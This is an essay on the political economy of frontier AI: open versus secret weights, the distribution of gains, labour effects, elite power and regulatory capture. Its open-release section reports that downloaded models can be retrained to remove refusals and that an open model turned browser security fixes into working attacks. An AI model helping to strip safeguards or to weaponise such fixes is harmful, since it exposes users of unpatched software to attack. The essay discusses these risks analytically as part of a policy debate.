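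Because Kimi's weights are published, a company that sells access to it has no training cost to recover. It can charge little more than the $17 and still compete with a firm a hundred times its size. So non-rivalry leads towards monopoly while the weights are secret and towards competition once they are public. Both can happen at once, with secret weights at the frontier and public ones a few months behind, though people often present them as rival forecasts.

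Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models in 2026 and many more providers of open models. Closed models kept most of the traffic on OpenRouter in 2025 despite their higher prices.

For outsiders, the main gain may be protection against being cut off. Public compute programmes are much too small to train a rival to OpenAI's models, but they look more useful for running a model that already exists. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips at least as fast as an H100, enough to serve about 7 million light users of Kimi. India's 38,000 subsidised chips could serve about 50 million if they were equally fast. A government with this much hardware could keep a basic service running for schools and hospitals even if a foreign developer withdrew access.

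People in the colonies who could not leave had no option like downloading a model. The Congolese could not copy their land and take the copy beyond the control of Leopold's agents. Downloading also has a clear advantage over running away to open land in Virginia, because that land was taken from the Powhatan.

This exit currently depends on China. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. American rules that slow Moonshot therefore also weaken the alternative for customers of American companies, both in the United States and abroad. Chinese officials could also end the free release of the country's best models if they decided those models were too valuable to give away.

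### The case against open release

Publishing weights spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, suspend an account or fix a fault in the safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. Constantin notes safety researchers' warnings that the safeguards on open models lag behind those on closed ones.

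In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Defenders have to publish the code of a fix, send it out and wait for people to install it, and a cheap model lets many more attackers exploit the delay.

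Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the cuts and 33.3 percent for the previous model, K3. The cuts lowered the score far less than general progress raised it, probably because a model that is very good at programming can work out much of the missing material. Competitors also don't have to make the same cuts. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test.

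In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept much of this argument but reject the usual remedy of restricting powerful AI to a few trusted hands. They would rather prevent a catastrophe by spreading AI widely and building defences against misuse. They argue that if AI were restricted, whoever controlled it would also control technological progress and most of the economy, and would have little reason to give that control up. They cite the Soviet state as a warning, because Marxist theory expected it to wither away and Stalin instead used it for terror. They add that a catastrophe would itself give governments a reason to seize control, so supporters of open AI should want strong defences more than anyone.

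Their proposed defences include using AI to rewrite old, insecure software, checking orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring sewage for fast-spreading germs, and installing ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs. They want governments to fund this work on the scale of the American programme that produced COVID-19 vaccines.

The reply is more convincing for hacking than for biology. A software fix is non-rival, so once it is written, defenders can copy it as easily as attackers can copy the model. Gaps remain because some of the oldest code runs power stations and water systems whose owners have few skilled programmers. Defenses against biological attacks, such as lamps and sewage monitors, are rival goods that have to be built and installed in each city. That could take years, while a model spreads in an afternoon. Drago and Laine answer that making a biological weapon also requires materials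 and laboratory skill, which a file doesn't supply. This gives defenders some time, though it is unclear how much.

A compromise would be to delay releasing weights. Moonshot waited 12 days between selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for 63 days so that defenders could use it first. If Moonshot had waited three more months, its model would have been about five months behind at release instead of two, and customers could still have bought access in the meantime. This seems a small sacrifice if defenders used the time well. But the country that most wanted the delay could not impose it on developers elsewhere, and one early release would defeat it.

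## Who receives the gains

Falling prices pass some of the value of AI to its users, but revenue figures don't show how much. If a customer pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $50 to her, she gains $30. If the developer spends $12 of her payment on renting chips that cost their owner $5 to buy and run, the owner gains $7. The remaining $8 goes towards the developer's staff, its next model and perhaps a profit. Adding up every company's revenue would count the $12 twice, so each group's gains need a separate measure.

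| Group | What it can gain | Usual measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' owners | Profit and more valuable shares | Company accounts, valuations | A valuation is a forecast |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Profit on hardware | Company accounts | Cloud companies rarely report AI separately |
| Business customers | Output worth more than the AI costs | Productivity, profits | Both change for many other reasons |
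| Consumers | Value above the price they pay | What they would accept to give AI up | People may misjudge the value |
| Workers | Better pay, more jobs | Payroll records | AI is hard to separate from the business cycle |
| Governments | Taxes and dividends | Budgets | Few budgets list AI separately |

The groups also overlap. Google supplies Anthropic with chips, resells its models, owns some of its shares and competes with it.

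### Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia

Anthropic's filings for a stock market listing give the first detailed financial accounts of a frontier developer. The company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but it made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It mainly blames expensive compute rented at short notice, along with $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, it made a profit of 15 percent of revenue. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

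OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts, so its figures come from investor documents that reached the press. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Forecasts based on recent sales need particular caution. In October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026).

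The figures for Nvidia are for an earlier quarter.

| Company | Three months to | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion (operating) |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion (operating, before share-based pay) |
| Nvidia | January 2026 | $68.1 billion | +$43.0 billion (after tax) |

A company earns no rent while its costs exceed its revenue, but investors clearly expect rent later. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion at its listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A 5 percent return on $1.4 trillion is $70 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Founders and employees who sell shares at such prices become rich even if the expected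 profits never arrive.

Nvidia already earns large rents. It kept 63 cents of every dollar of sales as profit in that quarter, and made a profit of about $120 billion in the year to January 2026. Part of this profit is a reward for investing in AI chips years before there was much demand for them, and competition from chips made by Google and others may reduce it. Other suppliers are also doing well. Federal Reserve staff find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that building data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips.

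Cloud companies have taken on more risk than Nvidia. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably invest more than $800 billion in 2026, up from $97 billion in 2020. In 2026, for the first time, their investment exceeds the cash their businesses generate (Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*). They are relying on customers like Anthropic, which has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic also sells through the cloud companies, with nearly half of its revenue coming through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

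Business customers have gained from competition between developers. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Whether these customers keep the savings or pass them on depends on the competition they face.

### The alchemist's 2 percent

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He inferred this from how profits respond to productivity. When a new method lowers a company's costs, the company keeps as extra profit whatever savings it doesn't pass on to buyers through lower prices. Using data on American business outside farming, Nordhaus found that companies kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and he judged that competition then eroded this share by about 20 percent a year. Over the life of an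 innovation, this came to roughly 2 percent.

He called the opposite belief, that a great invention must make its inventors rich, the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learned to turn lead into gold would expect to sell the gold at today's price, but the price would fall once others learned the method.

The estimate is an average, and some innovators, such as drug companies with patents, keep far more. AI developers might too, because training a frontier model costs too much for most competitors and developers can keep the weights secret. They could also use a model themselves instead of selling it. For example, a developer whose AI discovered a valuable drug could patent the drug and keep much of the profit.

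However, competition is eroding AI developers' advantages much faster than 20 percent a year. The price of a model as capable as Fable 5 fell by 80 percent in under five months.

Nvidia's profits don't fit Nordhaus's pattern so far. If $120 billion were 7 percent of the value created, AI's benefits would have to be about $1.7 trillion a year, far more than any current estimate for the United States. The most likely explanation is that investors are paying for most of the chips because they expect the benefits to come later. If the benefits don't come, much of Nvidia's profit will have been a transfer from those investors.

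### What users and the economy have gained

Free chatbots add almost nothing to a country's recorded output, so economists measure their value by asking people how much money they would accept to give them up. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson offered Americans a choice between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a payment. On average, users wanted $98. With about 82 million adult users, the benefit to American consumers was roughly $97 billion in 2024. The main developers collected about $7 billion from American users that year. Stanford University's AI Index estimated the benefit at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

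These estimates are large partly because a few heavy users raise the average. They may also include benefits that cancel out across users. A student may want $98 to give up a chatbot because all her classmates have one, although none of them would be worse off if they all gave it up together. Even if the true figure were half as large, consumers would have received benefits worth several times what they paid.

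Online shopping and fast internet access are precedents for this. Studies cited in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) found that both brought large gains to households. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman had predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or roughly $100 billion a year. Spending on data centres had risen by more, to 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, so much of the income went to producers abroad. Higher interest rates also discouraged other investment, such as housing.

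The effect rises to 0.6 percent when it includes the rise in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend more. Seven companies account for about 40 percent of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. The richest tenth of American households own nearly 90 percent of household-held shares, so this part of the gain is distributed very unequally.

Furman's estimate covers only the effects of spending. He thinks AI is also beginning to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues agree that the effect has been small and attribute the recent rise in productivity to earlier causes. Most companies still use AI lightly or not at all, so these findings are weak evidence of what it could do with wider use. In 2024 Acemoglu predicted a productivity gain of only about half a percent over ten years, assuming that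 AI would profitably take over about 5 percent of tasks. That share now looks too low, because AI agents can finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day.

### Pay and jobs so far

Carollo and colleagues find that, up to mid-2026, AI had small and mixed effects on the American labour market. But a small average effect can include losses in particular jobs. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and two co-authors studied payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that employment fell by 13 percent among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, relative to less exposed workers. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. Pay changed much less than employment. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies may explain some of the difference, although the difference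 remained when the researchers compared workers within the same firms.

Junior workers may be easier to replace because much of their work is routine and they have less knowledge that isn't written down. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman writes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of about 35. He worries about the people who used to learn by doing that work. An employer who stops hiring juniors saves money now, but other employers share the cost when experienced workers become scarce, so each employer has too little reason to keep training juniors.

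Workers who keep their jobs may not receive much of the gain either. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. Chatbots saved their users about 3 percent of their working time, but only 3 to 7 percent of that gain showed up as higher earnings. The study covers 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much weaker, and some of the saved time may not have benefited anyone. Still, it suggests that higher productivity doesn't automatically raise workers' pay.

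### Replacing a nurse or helping her

A hospital could use the same language model to answer patients' questions in place of a nurse or to help the nurse recognise a rare disease. Acemoglu argues that society can influence which kind of tool developers build. His Nobel lecture uses a curve to show how well off owners and workers can be at the same time. The choice of tool can move society to a different point on that curve or shift the whole curve.

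Suppose that owners have 8 units of income and workers have 7. A new technology automates jobs that people still do better, and owners then have 9 and workers 3. Total income falls from 15 to 12, but the owners prefer the new arrangement and would resist going back unless someone could compensate them. This is why Acemoglu doesn't trust the market to choose the most productive technology.

Unions and beliefs about fairness can both push society towards workers' end of the curve. In a study Acemoglu wrote with two co-authors, chief executives influenced by the idea that companies exist for their shareholders, which many had learned at business school, paid lower wages. He thinks AI developers' beliefs matter similarly. People who expect to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match humans at almost any mental task, are likely to measure progress by how much human work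 a model can do alone. In his interview with Edwards, Johnson calls the small group who decide what AI is for a "vision oligarchy".

Acemoglu's proposed remedies are fairly general. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) lists creating demand for tools that help workers, showing that such tools work, keeping markets open to new business models and investing in infrastructure. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), which is sympathetic to his aims, calls his proposals "all too vague". A more specific remedy would be for a public hospital to buy only software its nurses had tested and found useful, but private employers would still buy whatever cut their costs most.

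Tadepalli (2026) makes a more basic objection in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, arguing that a technology's effect on jobs depends on the whole economy. If software halves the hours an architect needs for each plan, and lower prices lead people to order three times as many plans, architects will have 50 percent more work. With the same software, half the work disappears if people order the same number of plans as before. In nineteenth-century America, machines took over almost all the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers grew because people bought so much more cloth.

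Tadepalli is right that nobody can label a tool "pro-worker" just by looking at it. But extra demand creates jobs only if some part of the work still needs a person. Once machines can do every step, higher demand leads to more machines. His objection therefore undermines Acemoglu's labels more than the worry behind them, and workers can take little comfort from it if AI keeps improving.

### Gans's case for experimentation

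In October 2026 Acemoglu posted questions about AI online, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026). Gans agrees that developers' choices matter. Someone always chooses a model's training objective, so training builds some people's preferences into the model. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its models without anything like a public convention.

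Acemoglu and Gans disagree about what to do. Acemoglu suspects that training has produced "distorted intelligence", which pursues its targets in ways nobody intended, and he would confine AI to safe domains, much as laboratories contain dangerous germs. Gans objects that this would stop most people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. He argues that under such a policy most current users would never have had AI and start-ups would have had no chance, though he admits he is biased because he has a stake in a start-up. He would deal with problems as they appear, as societies already do with flawed people.

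His objection is especially strong because it resembles Acemoglu's own theory. In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu argues that top-down institutions hold back innovation even when rulers want it, because too few people can try things. He cites Chinese academics who appear to change their research topics to please their deans. A wide ban on uses of AI could hold back innovation in the same way, and it would exclude many people who now benefit from AI.

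But dealing with problems afterwards works only when society can recover from them. A school can drop a bad tutoring program, but nobody can undo an attack with an engineered virus. Narrow limits on the most dangerous uses would leave teachers and small businesses free to experiment. Gans's approach also doesn't settle who gains, because employers who are free to experiment may try replacing staff.

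On his second question, who should decide, Acemoglu argues that if AI will transform society as much as its developers say, democratic institutions should choose its direction. He rejects the reply that competition and enlightened company leaders can be trusted to choose it. His argument is stronger for setting goals than for choosing technical designs, since a legislature can decide who should pay for retraining without knowing how a model works.

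### Giving everyone shares

Governments could spread ownership of AI without steering its development. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund, financed by a tax on private land and an annual tax on large companies of 2.5 percent of their market value, payable in shares. The fund would distribute the proceeds to all adults. Under the Windfall Clause, which Oxford researchers proposed in 2020, AI developers would promise to give away part of any profits that became enormous relative to the world economy. The promise costs developers little while such profits seem unlikely, but it would be hard to enforce against a company that had become that powerful.

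Governments have enacted much more modest measures, mostly without AI in mind:

- Under a law of 2025, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares. At 6 percent a year, it would grow to about $2,850 by the child's eighteenth birthday.
- The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, in return for grants it had mostly already promised.
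- Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982.
- Norway's fund owns more than 1 percent of Nvidia, so Norwegians already share in the AI boom without having a frontier developer.

Charitable ownership is another way to share the gains. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26 percent of the company, although later fundraising can dilute that stake. The foundation must spend the money from its stake on its mission, but the public has no right to a payment and doesn't elect the foundation's directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that elects most of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and the trust's shares carry no right to profits, so the trust can influence Anthropic's conduct but doesn't spread the company's income.

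Giving the public shares in AI developers would not currently replace anyone's wages. If the US government owned all of Anthropic and OpenAI at their November valuations, each American's share would be worth about $7,800, and paying out 4 percent a year would give each person about $310. This is less than users say they gain from chatbots, and people outside the United States would get nothing.

A public fund that owns shares in AI companies would work like insurance. If AI replaces a great deal of labour, these companies should become far more valuable just as people lose their wages. If the boom collapses, the fund would lose money, but people would probably still have jobs. A broad fund that includes chipmakers and cloud companies would be safer than one that holds only developers, because nobody knows which of these businesses will end up with the profits.

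### Is anyone taking from anyone?

Most of today's gains don't look like extraction. Consumers choose to use chatbots, get much more than they pay for and can leave. Nvidia's profits are far above normal, but its customers are some of the world's richest companies, which are spending heavily to design their own chips. Investors are voluntarily subsidising OpenAI's users. A young programmer who can't find work has lost a great deal, but an employer that doesn't hire her hasn't taken her labour.

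The exceptions are people who bear a cost they never agreed to. Illustrators who compete with models trained on their pictures are the clearest case. Households could also bear such a cost if regulators let electricity companies charge them for power lines built to supply data centres, because few can choose a different grid.

Many people benefit from using frontier AI, most of them modestly, while the enormous gains in wealth go mainly to people who already owned shares. Voluntary trade can produce this result without any extractive rule. It would become extraction if AI companies used their wealth to secure laws that keep out competitors, and then raised prices for customers who had no alternative.

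## How economic power could become lasting political power

Voluntary trade can make a company rich enough to change the rules for everyone else. Acemoglu describes a loop between wealth and political power. De jure power comes from law and political office, like the power of a senator or of a voter on election day. A company that can pay for a hundred lobbyists, or a union that can close a port, has de facto power, which comes from wealth, organisation or the ability to disrupt.

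Political institutions determine who has de jure power, and the distribution of wealth strongly influences who has de facto power. Both kinds of power shape economic rules, such as who may open a bank. People who gain income under those rules have more de facto power the next time the rules are debated. They can also change the political institutions, for example by taking the vote away from their opponents.

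The loop can keep one group in charge for a very long time, but it can also break. De facto power is often temporary, since a crowd that threatens revolution this year may have dispersed by the next. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why some elites gave poor people the vote. A frightened ruler can promise lower taxes, but people have little reason to believe him, because he can raise taxes again once the danger has passed. If he gives them the vote, they can enforce the promise.

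Promises to share the future profits of AI have the same weakness. If AI takes over most work, a promise that is already law is more likely to survive than one that depends on a company's goodwill.

### Why an elite may refuse to let its country get richer

If better institutions or new technology would make a country richer, its rulers could in principle allow the change and take a share of the gains. Acemoglu gives two reasons they may block it instead.

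Economic losers are powerful people whose incomes would fall because of an economic change. A family with a monopoly on salt loses money when anyone may sell salt, even if everyone else gains far more. The family might agree to the change in return for compensation, but governments often have no practical way to arrange it. Groups outside the elite can resist for the same reason. In nineteenth-century England, handloom weavers were among the leading Luddites, who fought the new textile machines until the government suppressed the movement.

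Political losers are powerful people who would gain money at first but might lose control of the government. Compensation doesn't solve this problem, because new rulers would have little reason to keep paying it.

Acemoglu's lecture includes a formula for when the fear of losing power outweighs the gain. Suppose an elite receives 10 a year under the present rules (uC). A new technology would raise this to 12 (uA), but with probability p the elite loses power after the first year and receives only 6 a year from then on (uB). The discount factor, δ, measures how much the elite cares about the future. If δ is 0.9, an income of 10 next year is worth 9 today. The elite blocks the technology if

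δ > (uA − uC) / (p(uA − uB))

With p = 0.4, the right-hand side is 2 / (0.4 × 6), or 0.83. An elite with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore blocks the technology. With p = 0.2, the right-hand side is 1.67. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so the elite never blocks it.

The table shows the total value of each choice when δ is 0.9. The last row adds an option that Acemoglu describes without numbers, in which the elite allows the technology but keeps it for its own businesses. The figures in that row are invented.

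| Choice | Yearly income while in power | Chance of losing power | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the technology | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Allow it freely | 12 | 0.4 | 98.4 |
| Allow it freely | 12 | 0.2 | 109.2 |
| Keep it for the elite's businesses | 11 | 0.1 | 105.5 |

Patience makes the elite less willing to allow the technology, even though it usually encourages investment. With p still at 0.4, an elite with a discount factor of 0.8 would allow the technology, because it cares less about the years after it might lose power. A ruler who feels safe may also allow reforms that a threatened one would block.

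When letting others use the technology freely carries a 40% chance of losing power, the elite does best by keeping it for itself. Acemoglu mentions Egypt, where generals became business owners, and expects arrangements like this to bring more surveillance and red tape.

### Why the leader keeps its weights and followers publish theirs

The same calculation can apply to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Suppose a leading developer earns 10 a year by keeping them secret. Publishing might bring in 12 if outsiders improve the model and the developer stays ahead, or 6 if rivals learn enough to overtake it. If the chance of losing its lead is 0.4, a developer that plans for the long term keeps the weights secret.

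A developer that is behind has less to lose by publishing its weights. If it earns 4 by keeping them secret, 7 if publishing succeeds and 3 if publishing fails, the threshold is 3 / (0.4 × 4), or about 1.9, so it always publishes. These numbers are invented, but the result fits what happened in 2026, when Moonshot and Amazon published the weights of strong models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept those of their best models secret.

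But a leading developer may keep its weights secret simply to protect its revenue. Publishing them could make it an economic loser even if it stayed ahead, because cloud companies could sell access to the same model for less. It may also fear misuse. So secret weights alone are weak evidence that a developer is trying to hold on to power.

Urging the government to restrict other developers' weights is more serious. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out that nobody can recall published weights, but closed developers would also profit from restrictions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". OpenAI says it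 supports open models within a national framework but hasn't explained how the framework would work.

### Elites that sell the new technology

AI developers differ in one important respect from the elites who, in Acemoglu's account, blocked new technology. Russia's rulers and Habsburg officials resisted railways and factories, whereas AI developers promote their technology as widely as they can. Much of the resistance to AI comes from ordinary people, such as those who live near data centres.

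Resistance to technology can come from ordinary people with specific grievances as well as from a selfish elite. Acemoglu notes that some Luddites objected to how employers used the machines rather than to the machines themselves. Many opponents of data centres similarly complain about electricity bills and water rather than about AI itself.

Developers could later become political losers. A company that dominated the economy might use its influence to block a newer kind of AI that threatened its position. For now, the closest precedents are merchants and industrialists who got rich from something new and then went into politics.

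### Venice and Standard Oil

In medieval Venice, a young merchant with little money could sail with goods that an investor at home had paid for and keep part of the profit. This trade made new families rich, and some of them won seats on the Great Council, the city's main political body. From 1297 the established families largely closed the council to newcomers. The council grew at first, to more than 1,000 members, because the reform admitted many existing families before it shut out the rest. The ruling families later reserved the most profitable trade for themselves. Acemoglu argues that this undermined the institutions that had made Venice unusually innovative and prosperous.

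The United States might have followed a similar path after the Civil War. Large companies such as Standard Oil and Carnegie Steel introduced many of the new industrial technologies, became more productive, took over their markets and began to gain political influence.

Political power then shifted away from them during the Progressive Era, a period of reform that ended around 1920. The reforms included antitrust laws, an income tax, the Federal Reserve, and more room for workers to bargain collectively. Acemoglu credits these changes with helping the American car industry combine rapid technical progress with rising wages.

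Venice and the United States distributed de jure power differently. Rich Venetian families sat on the council that decided who could join it. Standard Oil's owners could fund politicians, but they couldn't take the vote away from farmers and workers who wanted the company broken up. Reformers also won a constitutional amendment in 1913 that let voters choose US senators. State legislatures had chosen them before, which made seats easier to buy. The reforms were limited, though, because southern states were taking the vote away from most Black citizens in the same period.

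The American precedent is less reassuring because reform was slow. Congress passed its first antitrust law in 1890, but the Supreme Court didn't order the break-up of Standard Oil until 1911. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in one year, so a response that takes two decades could come after AI companies have used their wealth to change the rules. The Progressives could also count on workers whose labour employers needed, and future reformers may not be able to.

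These cases suggest that the laws companies win matter less than changes to who can overturn them. A tax break for data centres is easy to repeal if elections and courts still work, but it is much harder to undo a change that lets a company choose its own regulators or keeps its critics from voting.

### What the industry's money has bought

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) reports that more than a quarter of federal lobbyists were working on AI issues by early 2026. The figure shows how much is at stake in AI policy, but not who is winning, because a lobbyist for authors seeking payment for training data would count the same as one for OpenAI.

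Election spending is a more direct way to turn money into political power. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that it had $31 million left at the end of the second quarter of 2026, after passing $20 million to affiliated groups. More than 170 Democratic organisers and campaign staff urged party leaders to refuse its money. Leading the Future says it wants a "strong and thoughtful" national framework.

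AI companies are divided in their political spending. In February Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. This rivalry makes it harder for the companies to take over the government together, as the Venetian families did, though voters may still find AI money on both sides of the debate.

So far, political donations have bought AI executives less than they hoped. They helped to fund Donald Trump's election on the promise that he would leave the technology alone. By June 2026, after export controls on Anthropic and a government-managed launch for an OpenAI model, some of them were asking for formal rules (*Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation*, The Next Web, 2026). In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the industry's leaders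 as a political liability.

Informal decisions favour companies with good connections. When Amazon had concerns about an AI model, it went to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who already knew about the release of Mythos because large banks planned to use it (Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026)). A start-up with the same concern would probably have had trouble getting a meeting. Published rules would give it something to rely on besides access.

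On 29 September, at a lunch with Trump, executives of the largest AI companies signed a White House agreement described as "morally binding". Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Days before the signing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agreement may improve the companies' conduct, but it gave the public no new way to enforce their commitments.

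### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of this, including in August 2026. The accusation mattered more as Anthropic asked for stricter rules.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, he outlined a five-part law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the general pace of progress. He opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and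 undesirable. His plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one, and he suggests that the government could block training or releases (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic.

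Sacks called this plan regulatory capture too, and the suspicion is reasonable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification process would require, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. But critics of regulation also have interests. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raises the question of whether Sacks is being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team come from wealthy parts of the technology industry.

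Nobody can observe Amodei's motives, so it is more useful to look at the terms he proposes. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that states should be free to go further than the new federal law in most areas, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from liability. A company that mainly wanted protection would instead ask for a federal law that cancelled stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits.

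Anthropic took a similar position in Massachusetts, where it supported a bill with independent tests every six months, public reports and penalties that the state's attorney general could seek in court. OpenAI later endorsed a version without these requirements. However, Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, which protect national security but also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

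Most of the proposed rules could both limit a leading developer and protect it.

| Rule | How it limits the leader | How it could protect the leader |
|---|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait | The leader gives up part of its lead | Followers have to wait too |
| Testing and embedded evaluators | Outsiders can find and report faults | The cost is harder for small rivals to bear |
| Government power to block models | Officials can stop its most valuable product | Officials can stop a rival's product instead |
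| Limits on open weights | Hardly at all, if its own weights are secret | It loses its cheapest competitors |
| State laws and lawsuits stay in force | It faces more rules and possible damages | Large companies can handle many different laws more easily |

If the 60-to-90-day wait applied only to the leader, a competitor could close a gap as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days. If every developer had to wait when it reached the same level of ability, all of them would slow down and the leader would stay ahead.

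The cost of testing also depends on how the rules are designed. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20 percent for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this disparity by exempting smaller companies. The California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

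An exemption wouldn't help much with open weights, because a small company can publish a dangerous model. A ban on openly releasing only those models that fail a public test for hacking or biological weapons would be easier to defend than a general ban on open release.

The choice of regulator matters as much as the text of the law. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a campaign group, compares regulation to sport, where the referee can't also play for one of the teams. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The government can still listen to the companies, which know most about their own models, but an agency with its own budget and technical staff could check what they say.

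Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability but objects that Anthropic, while hoping its good practices will spread to competitors, also encourages them to go faster by pursuing more capable AI. Rules that every company follows could address this problem, but one company's good example can't.

### Staff, states, voters and the European Union

AI companies face opposition from several independent groups. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's staff had used their leverage in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman, but the letter's signatories wanted a change in government policy.

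Amodei gives an example of how staff influence their employers. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

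State governments have de jure power they can use without waiting for Congress. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. A lawsuit can win damages and expose internal documents, but it usually comes after people have been harmed. It also depends on state law, which is one reason the debate over a federal law that would override the states matters.

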